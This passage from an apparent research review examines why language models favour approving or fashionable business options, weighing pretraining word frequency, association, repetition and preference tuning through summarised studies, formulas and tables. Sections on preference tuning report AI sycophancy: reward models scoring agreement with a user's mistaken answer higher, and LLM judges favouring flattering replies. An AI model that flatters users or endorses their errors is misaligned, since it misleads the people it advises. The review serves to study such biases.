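| Ask for the worst option instead of the best | Common words still gain | Approving words lose | The usual advice loses |
| Move a common approving word to the rival option | Choice follows the word | Choice follows the word | Choice stays with the policy |
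| Describe a firm that most texts would advise differently | No change | No change | Choice changes |

More than one claim can be true. A base model should show all three tendencies to some degree, because pretraining teaches it to predict the next word. Probability theory splits its preference between two possible next words, A and B, after a context c:

log [P(A | c) / P(B | c)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + log [P(c | A) / P(c | B)]

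The first term on the right compares the raw frequency of A and B in all text. The second compares the share of each word's mentions that follow that context. Suppose "Chrome" is five times as common as "Firefox", but a mention of "Firefox" is eight times as likely to come after "I recommend". "Firefox" is then the more likely continuation, by 8 to 5.

A model has to give raw frequency this much weight to predict text well. The frequency claim explains a bias only if models give frequency more weight than this, or apply it to judgements where it doesn't belong. The association and repetition claims both concern the second term. The context that matters is praise of any kind for the association claim and the specific question for the repetition claim.

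### Why common words tend to be pleasant

Frequency is hard to separate from valence because people use many pleasant words more often than their opposites. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites and asked which word in each pair had the more favourable meaning. He then looked up how often each word appeared in a count of printed English. The word most students preferred was also the more common one in all but 28 pairs. The 77 pairs with the strongest agreement included only six exceptions. In one of these, 99 students preferred "peace" to "war", although "war" was more than twice as common.

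Zajonc's explanation was mere exposure, the idea that repeated contact with something is enough to make people like it more. The word counts only weakly support this, since people may write more about things they already like. His better evidence comes from experiments that varied how often people encountered nonsense words and symbols, which had no pleasant meaning.

A year later, Boucher and Osgood proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis, which holds that human communication has a universal bias towards the positive. On this view, people may well use some words more often because they already like them. Pretraining text can't settle which account is right for models, because a word in a sentence always appears with other words, whereas Zajonc used "mere" exposure to mean contact with the thing alone.

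A language can be positive because it contains more pleasant words than unpleasant ones, or because its speakers use each pleasant word more often. Only the second would link a word's frequency to its valence. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014) found strong evidence of the first. They paid native speakers of ten languages to rate about 10,000 common words per language from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest), and collected 50 ratings for each word. The median word scored above the neutral 5 in all 24 collections of text. But common words were rated barely happier than rarer ones, with the average score typically falling by only about 0.1 over 10,000 places in the frequency ranking. *Positivity of the English language* (2011) reports much the same pattern for English alone.

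Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2011), in *Positive words carry less information than negative words*, found a clearer link using shorter lists of English, German and Spanish words, which earlier researchers had chosen to range evenly from unpleasant to pleasant. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average valence of the English list rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when they weighted words by their frequency on the web. The correlation between valence and the logarithm of frequency was 0.37 in English and similar in the other two languages.

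Garcia and colleagues suspected that online raters lean towards agreeable answers, especially when a survey asks about happiness. In *Reply to Garcia et al*, Dodds and colleagues (2015) answered later criticism of this kind by noting that their raters had scored words like "the" and "of" as neutral. They also objected to their critics' word list. For English books, the correlation between happiness and frequency was 0.105 using the critics' list and log frequency, and 0.042 using Dodds and colleagues' own list of 5,000 common words and frequency rank. Common words were rated slightly happier in both cases.

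Based on the squared correlations, frequency accounts for about 14% of the variation in English valence in the highest estimate and 0.2% in the lowest. The choice of words probably explains much of the gap. A list of only the most common words leaves out the rare ones, where a difference in valence might show, and a list picked for emotional range leaves out most ordinary vocabulary. *Affective biases in English are bi-dimensional* (2014) also finds very different patterns depending on whether one counts distinct words or their occurrences. Researchers studying models therefore can't assume that the overlap between frequency and valence is negligible, and have to control for it in the words they test.

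### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this for reward models, which score answers so that a language model can be trained to produce higher-scoring ones. They used ten publicly available reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, all built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama models. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a unit of text that a model processes, such as a word, part of a word, a piece of code or an emoji. The Gemma models have about 256,000 tokens and the Llama models about 128,000. Because the researchers scored every token, the result couldn't depend on which words they chose to test. They then repeated this with "best" and "worst" in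 place of "greatest".

The top answers were mostly abstract words with warm associations. One Gemma-based model put "LOVE" and "felicity" first, and a Llama-based model from the same developer put "freedom" first. Rare words could also score very high. The Gemma-based model gave a high score to "sonder", which a writer coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

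Positive words generally scored higher as answers to "greatest" and "best", as they should. Christian and colleagues then tested whether common words also scored higher, using a published frequency list for written and spoken English. They repeated the test holding each word's sentiment rating constant. The table shows the number of models in which common words scored significantly higher.

| Question | Without sentiment control | With sentiment control |
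|---|---|---|
| Best thing | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The results for "worst" are the most informative. Common words tend to be pleasant, and if that were the only reason they did well, they should do badly when the question asks for the worst. They still scored higher in seven models, and in eight after controlling for sentiment, which had lowered their scores.

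For "best", frequency and valence affect scores in the same direction, and most of the apparent bonus for frequent words disappeared once the researchers separated the two. Christian and colleagues write that the adjustment did not abolish the frequency effect. That is true of the three questions together, but for "best", the question closest to a request for advice, the effect remained in only two of ten models.

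The drop from ten to two may exaggerate the role of valence. The second analysis could include only words with a sentiment rating, which are probably a small part of the vocabulary, and a real effect is harder to detect in a smaller sample. The counts also don't show how large the bonus is. The ten models share two families of base models, and several come from the same developers, so they are not ten independent tests.

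Christian and colleagues compare the bonus for common words to the mere-exposure effect and suggest that reward models inherit it from the base models they are built on. The bonus may instead exist because common words make better answers. "War" is a more useful reply to the question about the worst thing than the name of an obscure parasite, and a rater who had to look up the parasite might reasonably mark it down. The bonus on the "worst" question shows that frequency matters apart from valence, but it doesn't show that using frequency is a mistake.

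The experiment is also limited evidence about recommendations because each answer was a single word, so any bonus for that word directly raised the answer's score. In a business case, the prompt already contains both strategies and whatever the user has explained about the firm, and the model can reply "the first one" without using either name. A bonus for common words would then have to affect how the model reads the prompt, which the experiment didn't test.

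The frequency list is another weakness because it measures how common words are in English, not in the models' pretraining text. Developers rarely publish that text, but the OLMo models are an exception. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens used to pretrain two of them and counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. They then asked the models which of two items was more popular. The larger model's ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the mention counts.

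Wikipedia page views, an outside measure, also correlated well with the counts, at 0.76, but the correlation fell to 0.10 among the items with the fewest mentions. An outside measure can therefore separate famous items from obscure ones and still be nearly useless for ranking the obscure ones. General word lists may fail in the same way for management jargon, most of which is rare in ordinary English. The experiment provides little evidence about bias in advice, because how often people mention something is a good clue to its popularity.

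### When the most familiar name loses

Models often recommend a different brand from the one they most readily name, which suggests that word frequency doesn't dominate their recommendations. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, and separately asked them to recommend one and then say which they would pick. The most common answer changed in 26 categories, generally from a market leader to a smaller or more specialist brand, such as from Nike to Brooks for running shoes. Market leaders presumably get more mentions in pretraining text, so raw frequency predicts the wrong pick in most of these categories.

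These models had been through later training, which could have caused the change, but Parikh found part of it in base models too. The base model behind Tulu 3, an open model, continued "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. In 16 categories, the 102 models recommended a different brand from the one they named. Phrasing the sentence as advice raised the recommended brand's share in 7 to 10 of those categories, depending on the base model, and lowered it in at most one.

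So pretraining alone can lead a model to recommend a particular brand. This is good evidence against raw frequency as the main influence, but it doesn't distinguish association from repetition. The base model may complete the prompt with Firefox because people write warmly about it in general (association), or because people who answer this question tend to recommend it (repetition).

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of factual errors in language models, tested whether such pairings cause preferences. The study further trained existing models on text in which a cue appeared more often with one candidate answer than with another. The models had almost no preference when the two pairings were equally frequent, but as one pairing became more frequent, their preference shifted towards it. The shift was about ten times steeper for Mistral's Ministral model than for Llama. The pairings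 were factual and did not express approval, so the experiment supports the mechanism behind the association claim but does not show whether it applies to words like "innovative".

Counting the positive words near a term can overstate how much approval surrounds it. *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews* (2021) reports that even negative reviews contain more positive words than negative ones, often because reviewers negate the positive words. For example, "not very innovative" criticises a product but still adds one to the count for "innovative".

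The best evidence for repetition comes from politics. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled training documents for three open model families and had a language model classify their stances on eight policy issues, including migration and social welfare. They scored the training data on each issue as follows:

stance = (documents in favour − documents against) / (documents in favour + documents against)

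They then compared these scores with the models' own answers to 239 political statements. The correlation was 0.88, and most of the base models already showed the match. Each statement came in several versions, including a negated one and one with the opposite meaning, and a model got a strong score only if it took a consistent side across them. A preference for particular words would be unlikely to produce that consistency, so the result fits the idea that models repeat a position better than the idea that they rely on word association.

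The correlation covers only eight issues. If each issue is one data point, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1. The stances in the training sets were also very similar, even though Ceron and colleagues had picked models whose data didn't overlap. The comparison therefore can't show whether a model trained on text with a different majority would take the other side, which is the clearest prediction of the repetition claim.

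### Frequency and the choice of "differentiation"

How well raw word frequency explains a preference for differentiation depends on the alternative's name. The trendslop study called it "commoditization", which is almost certainly a less common word than "differentiation", so frequency predicts the choice that the models made. If the alternative were called "low cost", frequency would predict the opposite choice, because "low" and "cost" are more common words than "differentiation". A model that preferred differentiation under both names would be choosing the less common wording in the second case.

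A raw count of "differentiation" would also overstate how often the word refers to a business strategy in training data, because biologists use it for cells and mathematicians for calculus. With "low cost", the separate words are a poor guide to how people view the phrase. In Zajonc's survey, 98 of 100 students preferred "high" to "low", but most customers would rather have a low cost than a high one.

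Of Zajonc's students, 61% preferred "different" to "same", although "same" was about one and a half times as common in his word counts, so a preference for difference may go against frequency. A larger share, 78%, preferred "long" to "short", and "long" was six times as common. Frequency therefore probably favours "long-term" over "short-term", as the models did.

Word frequency correctly predicts two of the three choices in the trendslop abstract, but in both the more common word is also the more approving one. Frequency and approval conflict only over automation and augmentation. "Automation" is surely the more common word, but the models mostly chose augmentation.

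## The preference-tuning explanation: raters and reward models

Preference tuning could make a model choose augmentation even if its pretraining text favoured automation. Raters would only have to prefer answers that recommend augmentation, or use the word, somewhat more often than not.

Raters' choices can change a model a great deal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. People wrote example answers for GPT-3 to learn from and then ranked the model's own answers. Evaluators preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But a ranking doesn't record whether an answer won because its advice was good or because it sounded encouraging.

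### From a rater's choice to a model's

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain how raters' choices become scores. Developers usually train the reward model with the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which assumes that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

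Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 0.5 gives 62%. Training adjusts the scores to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over all the rated pairs:

loss = −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

The loss for a pair is 0.69 if the two answers have equal scores, 0.47 if the chosen answer scores 0.5 higher, and 0.97 if it scores 0.5 lower. If raters pick the answer that says "collaborate" over an equally good one that says "compete" 62% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the "collaborate" answer scores about 0.5 higher.

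Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity that tuning then maximises as

average reward − (1/β) × divergence from the starting model

where the divergence measures how far the probabilities of answers have moved. The best possible solution is the tuning formula given earlier, or in short

tuned probability ∝ starting probability × exp(β × reward)

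A larger β means a weaker penalty and so stronger tuning. (Rafailov and colleagues use β for the weight of the penalty, so their β is the reciprocal of this one.) The starting model is normally one already trained on example answers, not the base model.

In an invented example, a model recommends "collaborate" 60% of the time and "compete" 40% of the time before tuning, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The reward for "collaborate" is 0.5 higher. With β = 2, tuning multiplies the odds by exp(1), or 2.7, and raises its share to 80%. With β = 5, tuning multiplies the odds by exp(2.5), or 12.2, and raises its share to 95%.

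| Share choosing "collaborate" before tuning | After, β = 2 | After, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 50% | 73% | 92% |
| 40% | 64% | 89% |

So tuning can strengthen a preference the model already has, create one, or reverse one. It can also amplify a modest majority among raters. If raters prefer "collaborate" 62% of the time, strong tuning produces a model that recommends it at least 89% of the time from any of these starting points.

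Real training only approximates this solution, but Shapira and colleagues found that behaviour moves in the direction the rewards predict. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. This is good evidence for the link between reward and behaviour, but they collected no new ratings, so the link between raters and reward rests on their mathematics and earlier research.

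### Jargon, vagueness and flattery

Reward models don't always score answers the way the people they stand in for would. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features of answers: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to add the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, following *RATE*'s method.

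In their example of jargon, the plain answer says exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the altered one says it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". A sycophantic answer praises the user's "insightful question". A vague one mentions many aspects of a subject without explaining any.

Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data, chose between the two versions. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human choice. The reward models picked the longer answer 60.1% of the time, while people picked it 33.7% of the time. For the answer with jargon, the rates were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models picked the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did.

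The reward models chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, so they showed almost no preference about jargon, which people disliked. They disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. Unrelated choices with the same overall rates would disagree on about 49%, so the reward models' choices did not help predict which answers people would find overloaded.

The reward models also disagreed with the human judges more than half the time on vagueness, and they chose the vague answer about 61% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the human judges for vagueness were three of the researchers, who knew what they were testing. The vague answer in the paper's printed example is also a long series of points with headings, so the models may have preferred vague answers partly for their structure.

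The reward models picked the sycophantic version less often than people did. Three chatbots acting as LLM judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked it more often than people, about 75–85% of the time compared with about half.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 54.4% corresponds to a reward lead of only 0.18, but with β = 5 that would move a model from giving the answer with jargon half the time to giving it 71% of the time.

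Technical questions often deserve technical answers, and the better-informed answer may contain more jargon, so these figures don't show that raters liked jargon for its own sake. The labels also may not all reflect human taste, since another study classes this collection as a hybrid of human and other ratings. The test pairs added jargon to answers that didn't need it, which may be why people rejected it much more often there.

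To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further to prefer the original chosen answer. This took only 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Change in how often models chose the altered answer | Change in disagreement with people |
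|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Retraining clearly helped with vagueness and jargon, but average disagreement across the five features fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%, and it may have risen for structure and sycophancy. This pattern is to be expected, because the feature always belongs to the worse answer in the training examples, so the reward model learns to mark it down even where people like it. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed, so retraining seems to have done little harm elsewhere. But GPT-4o wrote both the training examples and the test pairs, using the same instructions, so the models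 may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon.

None of the five features is approving vocabulary. Jargon can make an answer sound expert without praising anything, and the flattery praised the user rather than an option. *RATE* comes closer because it measures the effect of sentiment. The sentiment of film reviews affected several leading reward models' scores more than a simple comparison of positive and negative reviews suggested. But changing "the worst movie" to "the best movie" changes the reviewer's verdict as well as the tone, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of empty praise.

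### A preference for familiar text

Tuning could also strengthen a preference for fashionable strategies even if raters had no opinion about them. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters favour familiar, predictable text, a tendency it calls typicality bias. It measures how typical an answer is by the probability a base model gives to its words.

Zhang and colleagues' best test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. A typicality advantage of one standard deviation raised an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 42% or 47%, depending on which of two base models was used to measure typicality. Matching on correctness removes the most obvious alternative explanation, but typical text may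 also be clearer, and clarity is a good reason to rate an answer as helpful.

Zhang and colleagues also checked four other datasets with five base models, without matching on correctness. The preferred answer was the more typical one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. They describe this as consistently 4 to 12 points above chance, but the lowest figure is only 1.6 points above chance, within the sampling error for 2,500 pairs. One of the four datasets had been labelled by GPT-4 rather than by people.

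To show what typicality bias does in tuning, they split the reward into an answer's true usefulness and a bonus of α times the logarithm of its starting probability. Putting this into the tuning formula, with β as above, gives

tuned probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × usefulness)

If "collaborate" and "compete" are equally useful, only the first factor matters. Suppose α is 0.5, an invented value. A model that starts at 60% for "collaborate" rises to 69% with β = 2 and 81% with β = 5. A model that starts at 50% stays there, and one that starts at 40% falls to 31% and 19% for the same two values of β. Typicality bias can only enlarge an existing lean, whereas a reward for the word itself could create one. A model tuned this way could recommend collaboration to nearly everyone because of its pretraining text and raters' general taste for the familiar, even if no rater favoured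 collaboration.

Later training narrows models' answers. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), tuned models asked to pick evenly among options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. Typicality bias is probably not the only reason. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists it as one of several proposed causes and cites evidence that the narrowing grows at every stage of later training. In the standard sequence, one stage uses example answers and involves no comparisons by raters.

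### Words that became common after tuning

Some words become far more common after later training, although typicality bias should make rare words rarer. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had a base and a tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The tuned model used "underscore" as a verb 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the base model, and "nuanced" 51.4 times, compared with 0.6.

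The exact ratios are unreliable, because 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in all the base model's text. The overall pattern is much firmer, because the tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used all but one of them more often than they appear in the real second halves of the abstracts.

The base model hardly used these words, so later training is unlikely to have only sharpened an existing preference. Something in that training must have favoured them. Juzek and Ward consider learning from human preferences the most plausible cause, though the tuned model had also learned from example answers and safety training. They tested this with their own rating task.

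Juzek and Ward had the tuned model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. They removed versions containing the best-known AI words, such as "realm", in case participants recognised them. From the rest they chose 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version containing many overused words and one containing few. The 400 participants came from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often recruit raters there. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings. The version with more overused words won 52.4% of them.

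They report this preference as highly significant, but their test treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts. Its estimate is again 52.4%, but they tested whether that differs from zero, not from an even split of 50%. The same figures imply a margin of error of about three percentage points, so there may be no true preference.

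Even if it is real, the preference is small. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.1, shared among all the words that differed between two abstracts. Multiplying one word's use by 29, as happened with "underscore", would require a β of about 35 even if that word accounted for the whole lead. Raters chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. Juzek and Ward suggest that participants may have noticed the word and disliked it. If so, people who rated answers before it became a familiar sign of AI writing might have reacted differently.

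The comparison of the two Llama models is therefore strong evidence that later training changes vocabulary, but the rating experiment is weak evidence that raters' taste is the reason. The words are also mostly academic rather than approving. "Underscore" and "nuanced" make prose sound scholarly, but they do much less than "innovative" to recommend a business plan.

### From wording an answer to choosing an option

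Rewarding a model for how it words an answer doesn't necessarily make it prefer an option described in similar words. As with the bonus for common words, the model can answer the furniture maker with "the first option" without repeating "innovative, future-ready". If the reward depends only on the words of the answer, the lead is then zero, and no value of β will produce a preference.

The answer could bridge this gap by repeating the description. A model that writes "I recommend the innovative, future-ready approach" receives whatever reward those words carry, and an attractive description also makes an uplifting explanation easier to write. This could affect long business advice, but it fits the tool experiments less well. Wang's agents only had to call a tool, and the call didn't need to contain any praise, yet praise still raised a tool's share by as much as 44 points.

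Tuning may have a broader effect, changing how the model responds to approving words wherever they occur, including in the prompt. This is plausible because the same network reads the question and writes the answer, but it is an assumption about how training generalises, which the formula doesn't address. *RATE* notes that it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivities carry over to the behaviour of a model tuned on it. Shapira and colleagues don't settle this either, because the reward and the behaviour they studied both concerned agreement with the user.

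Raters may also have compared answers that recommended different policies and preferred collaboration or augmentation as policies. The recommendation itself would then directly earn a higher reward. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters sometimes favour answers that match their own beliefs, and Claude's reluctance to argue for competition in Lerer's pilot could have begun this way. But this would be a preference for a policy, so it should persist when the policy is renamed.

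A researcher could start with an easy test on a public reward model. They would give it the furniture maker's question with the phrase attached to the first option, score the bare answers "the first option" and "the second option", then move the phrase to the second option and score them again. If the option with the phrase scores higher both times, the reward model is scoring it higher because of its description. Tuning could then pass this bias on to a chatbot, even if the chatbot never repeated the phrase.

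Even if the lead doesn't move, the researcher would need a training experiment, because rewarding approving answers could affect a model's choices in ways that the reward model's scores don't reveal. The researcher would tune two copies of one starting model on pairs of answers with the same content, rewarding approving wording in one copy and plain wording in the other. None of the training questions would ask for a choice between options. Both copies would then take the swap test, answering once with a single letter and once at length. If the phrase attracted more choices in the copy trained to write approvingly, even when it answered with a letter, then training on wording would have changed which options the model prefers. A difference only in the longer answers would suggest repetition. The researcher would also need to show the training pairs to human raters, because the experiment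 alone wouldn't show whether raters prefer approving wording.

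## Experiments that separate pretraining from later training

If preferences come from pretraining, reward models built on different language models should keep different preferences even after identical later training. Christian and colleagues tested this in 2026. They started with the ten public reward models from the earlier word-scoring experiment, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, and had them score answers to 54 phrasings of a question about the best or worst thing ever. The answers were nouns from a psychologists' dictionary of agency words, which relate to individual goals (such as "freedom" and "success"), and communion words, which relate to other people (such as "love" and "friends").

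When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. These preferences are relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the whole vocabulary, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

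The difference was older than the reward models. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the nouns, and found the same split in both the pretrained versions and the later, instruction-tuned ones. They also used the tuning formula in reverse, treating Llama as a tuned version of Gemma and working out what reward would have produced it. That reward is proportional to log q − log p, where p and q are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give to a word. The difference can be huge for junk that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

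score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

If Gemma gave "Freedom" a 10% chance and Llama gave it 40%, its score would be 0.35. A token that one model gave a one-in-a-billion chance and the other a one-in-a-million chance would have a much larger log difference but a score of almost zero. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

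Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical settings and the same 77,000 preference pairs. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. The preference data pulled the two models towards each other, raising the Gemma-based model's scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model's scores for words such as "marriages".

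In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, the gap shrank as the number of pairs grew, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Even that many were not enough for a third model, Qwen, which leaned towards communion more than Gemma did. Another developer's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method is designed to preserve the starting model's language abilities, which may also preserve its preferences.

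This is strong evidence that the starting model matters, but weaker evidence about pretraining, because the reward models in the training experiment started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma. Meta's and Google's later training of these models could have contributed to the gap. The pretrained versions show a similar split, which suggests that later training did not create the whole gap.

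"Freedom" and "love" are both approving words, so the study shows which approving words a model favours, not why it favours approving words at all. Comparing models can only reveal the causes of their differences. If all pretraining text or all raters favoured approving words equally, Llama and Gemma would share the preference and the comparison would not detect it. That leaves a serious gap in explaining trendslop, where models from different developers mostly made the same choices.

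### Swapping the instruction data

Instruction tuning trains a model on example answers to instructions, usually before any preference tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tuned each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Flan and Tulu-2. Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks, and Tulu-2 consists of conversations with an assistant. The researchers trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples.

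They tested each model for 32 cognitive biases. To test anchoring, for example, they asked the model what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether the share should exceed 74%. The difference between the two answers gave a score from −1 to 1, so each model had 32 scores. The table shows the average distance between these sets of scores.

| Models grouped by | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
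|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Chance | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, while models with the same instruction data were about 4% closer. The base model clearly mattered more, but two models with the same base were still almost as far apart as two with different bases. The conclusion that pretraining is the main source of the biases therefore seems too strong. Some of the remaining distance comes from the random seeds.

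OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so their pretraining text may not fully explain the difference between them. The researchers also used a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights, which could have left more of the base model's behaviour intact. But they found the same grouping in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained in full, so the method probably didn't cause the grouping.

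The model doesn't learn from raters' comparisons with either dataset, so the experiment doesn't test preference tuning. It is evidence that pretraining matters more than the choice of example answers.

### Why tuned models can still look more biased

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same three researchers and a colleague, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It found that tuned models were mostly more biased than their base models. One of the biases was the certainty effect, in which people tend to prefer a guaranteed prize to a risky one that is worth more on average. Another was belief bias, in which people judge whether an argument is logically valid partly by how believable its conclusion is.

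The table combines scores from the two studies. Positive scores match the human bias.

| Bias | T5, base → tuned | Mistral, base → tuned | OLMo, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.00 → −0.13 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 | 0.04 → −0.32 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.00 → 0.53 |

The findings are compatible because one is about how strong the biases are and the other is about which biases a model has. In the first two rows, tuning moved T5 and OLMo away from zero in opposite directions. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most OLMo-based models stayed negative and most T5-based ones stayed positive, which suggests that the base model largely determined the direction of the biases that instruction tuning made visible.

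Some biases may also be present in a base model but hidden because the model struggles with the question format. The earlier study scored base models by the probabilities they gave to a fixed set of answers, and tuned models by the text they wrote. When the researchers put a few unrelated choices in the prompt, such as one between a white and a black shirt, base Mistral's certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned model's 0.29. The other base models' scores stayed low, so trouble with the format can't explain the whole difference between base and tuned models.

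A bias that persists when the question is reworded is more likely to come from pretraining. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3 7B to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, at four stages of training. They called a preference deep if the model usually gave the same answer and mostly kept it across 30 everyday scenarios, and shallow if it gave the answer only when asked directly. From the base model to the final one, deep preferences rose from 9.8% to 12.6% of the questions, and shallow ones from 8.0% to 38.9%.

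The trendslop models often kept the same strategy when researchers reworded the prompt. That might suggest the preference came from pretraining, but the evidence for this link comes from tasks such as naming a butterfly, which is quite different from choosing a strategy. Even in those tasks, among the most persistent preferences after instruction tuning, the base model had favoured the same answer in only 62% of cases.

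Evidence on other biases is mixed. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models almost never follow misleading cues that sway tuned models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found a mechanism for agreeing with the user in a base model, but later training more than doubled the average effect of the mechanism's ten strongest early components. *SoundnessBench* (2026) found no such increase on research proposals, where a base model recognised 19.0% of the weak ones and its tuned version recognised 19.2%.

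Later training can also reduce a bias. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) studied how models lose sight of the user's goal when giving advice. OLMo 2's error rate fell from 35.2% in the base model to 24.8% after instruction tuning and 9.6% after preference tuning. No general rule predicts how later training will affect a preference for approving words.

### What preference tuning changes

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, followed the choice between honest and kind wording during preference tuning. In one of their scenarios, someone asks an expert how a cake tasted, and the expert privately gives it one star out of five. The model chooses what the expert would say from eight options, which include indirect ones such as "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues explained the choices with a formula developed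 for human politeness:

chance of a remark ∝ exp(α × [a × informativeness + b × kindness + c × impression])

The weights a, b and c show how much the speaker cares about informing the listener, making them feel good, and appearing to strike a certain balance between honesty and kindness. A larger α means the speaker follows these goals more consistently.

Researchers tuned Qwen and Llama on two collections of preference data with two tuning methods, giving eight combinations. The weights the models gave to kindness and informativeness changed most in the first quarter of training. Models gave more weight to kindness when tuned on data from human raters that emphasised harmlessness, and more to informativeness when tuned on synthetic data that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions. But Qwen gave informativeness more weight than Llama did throughout.

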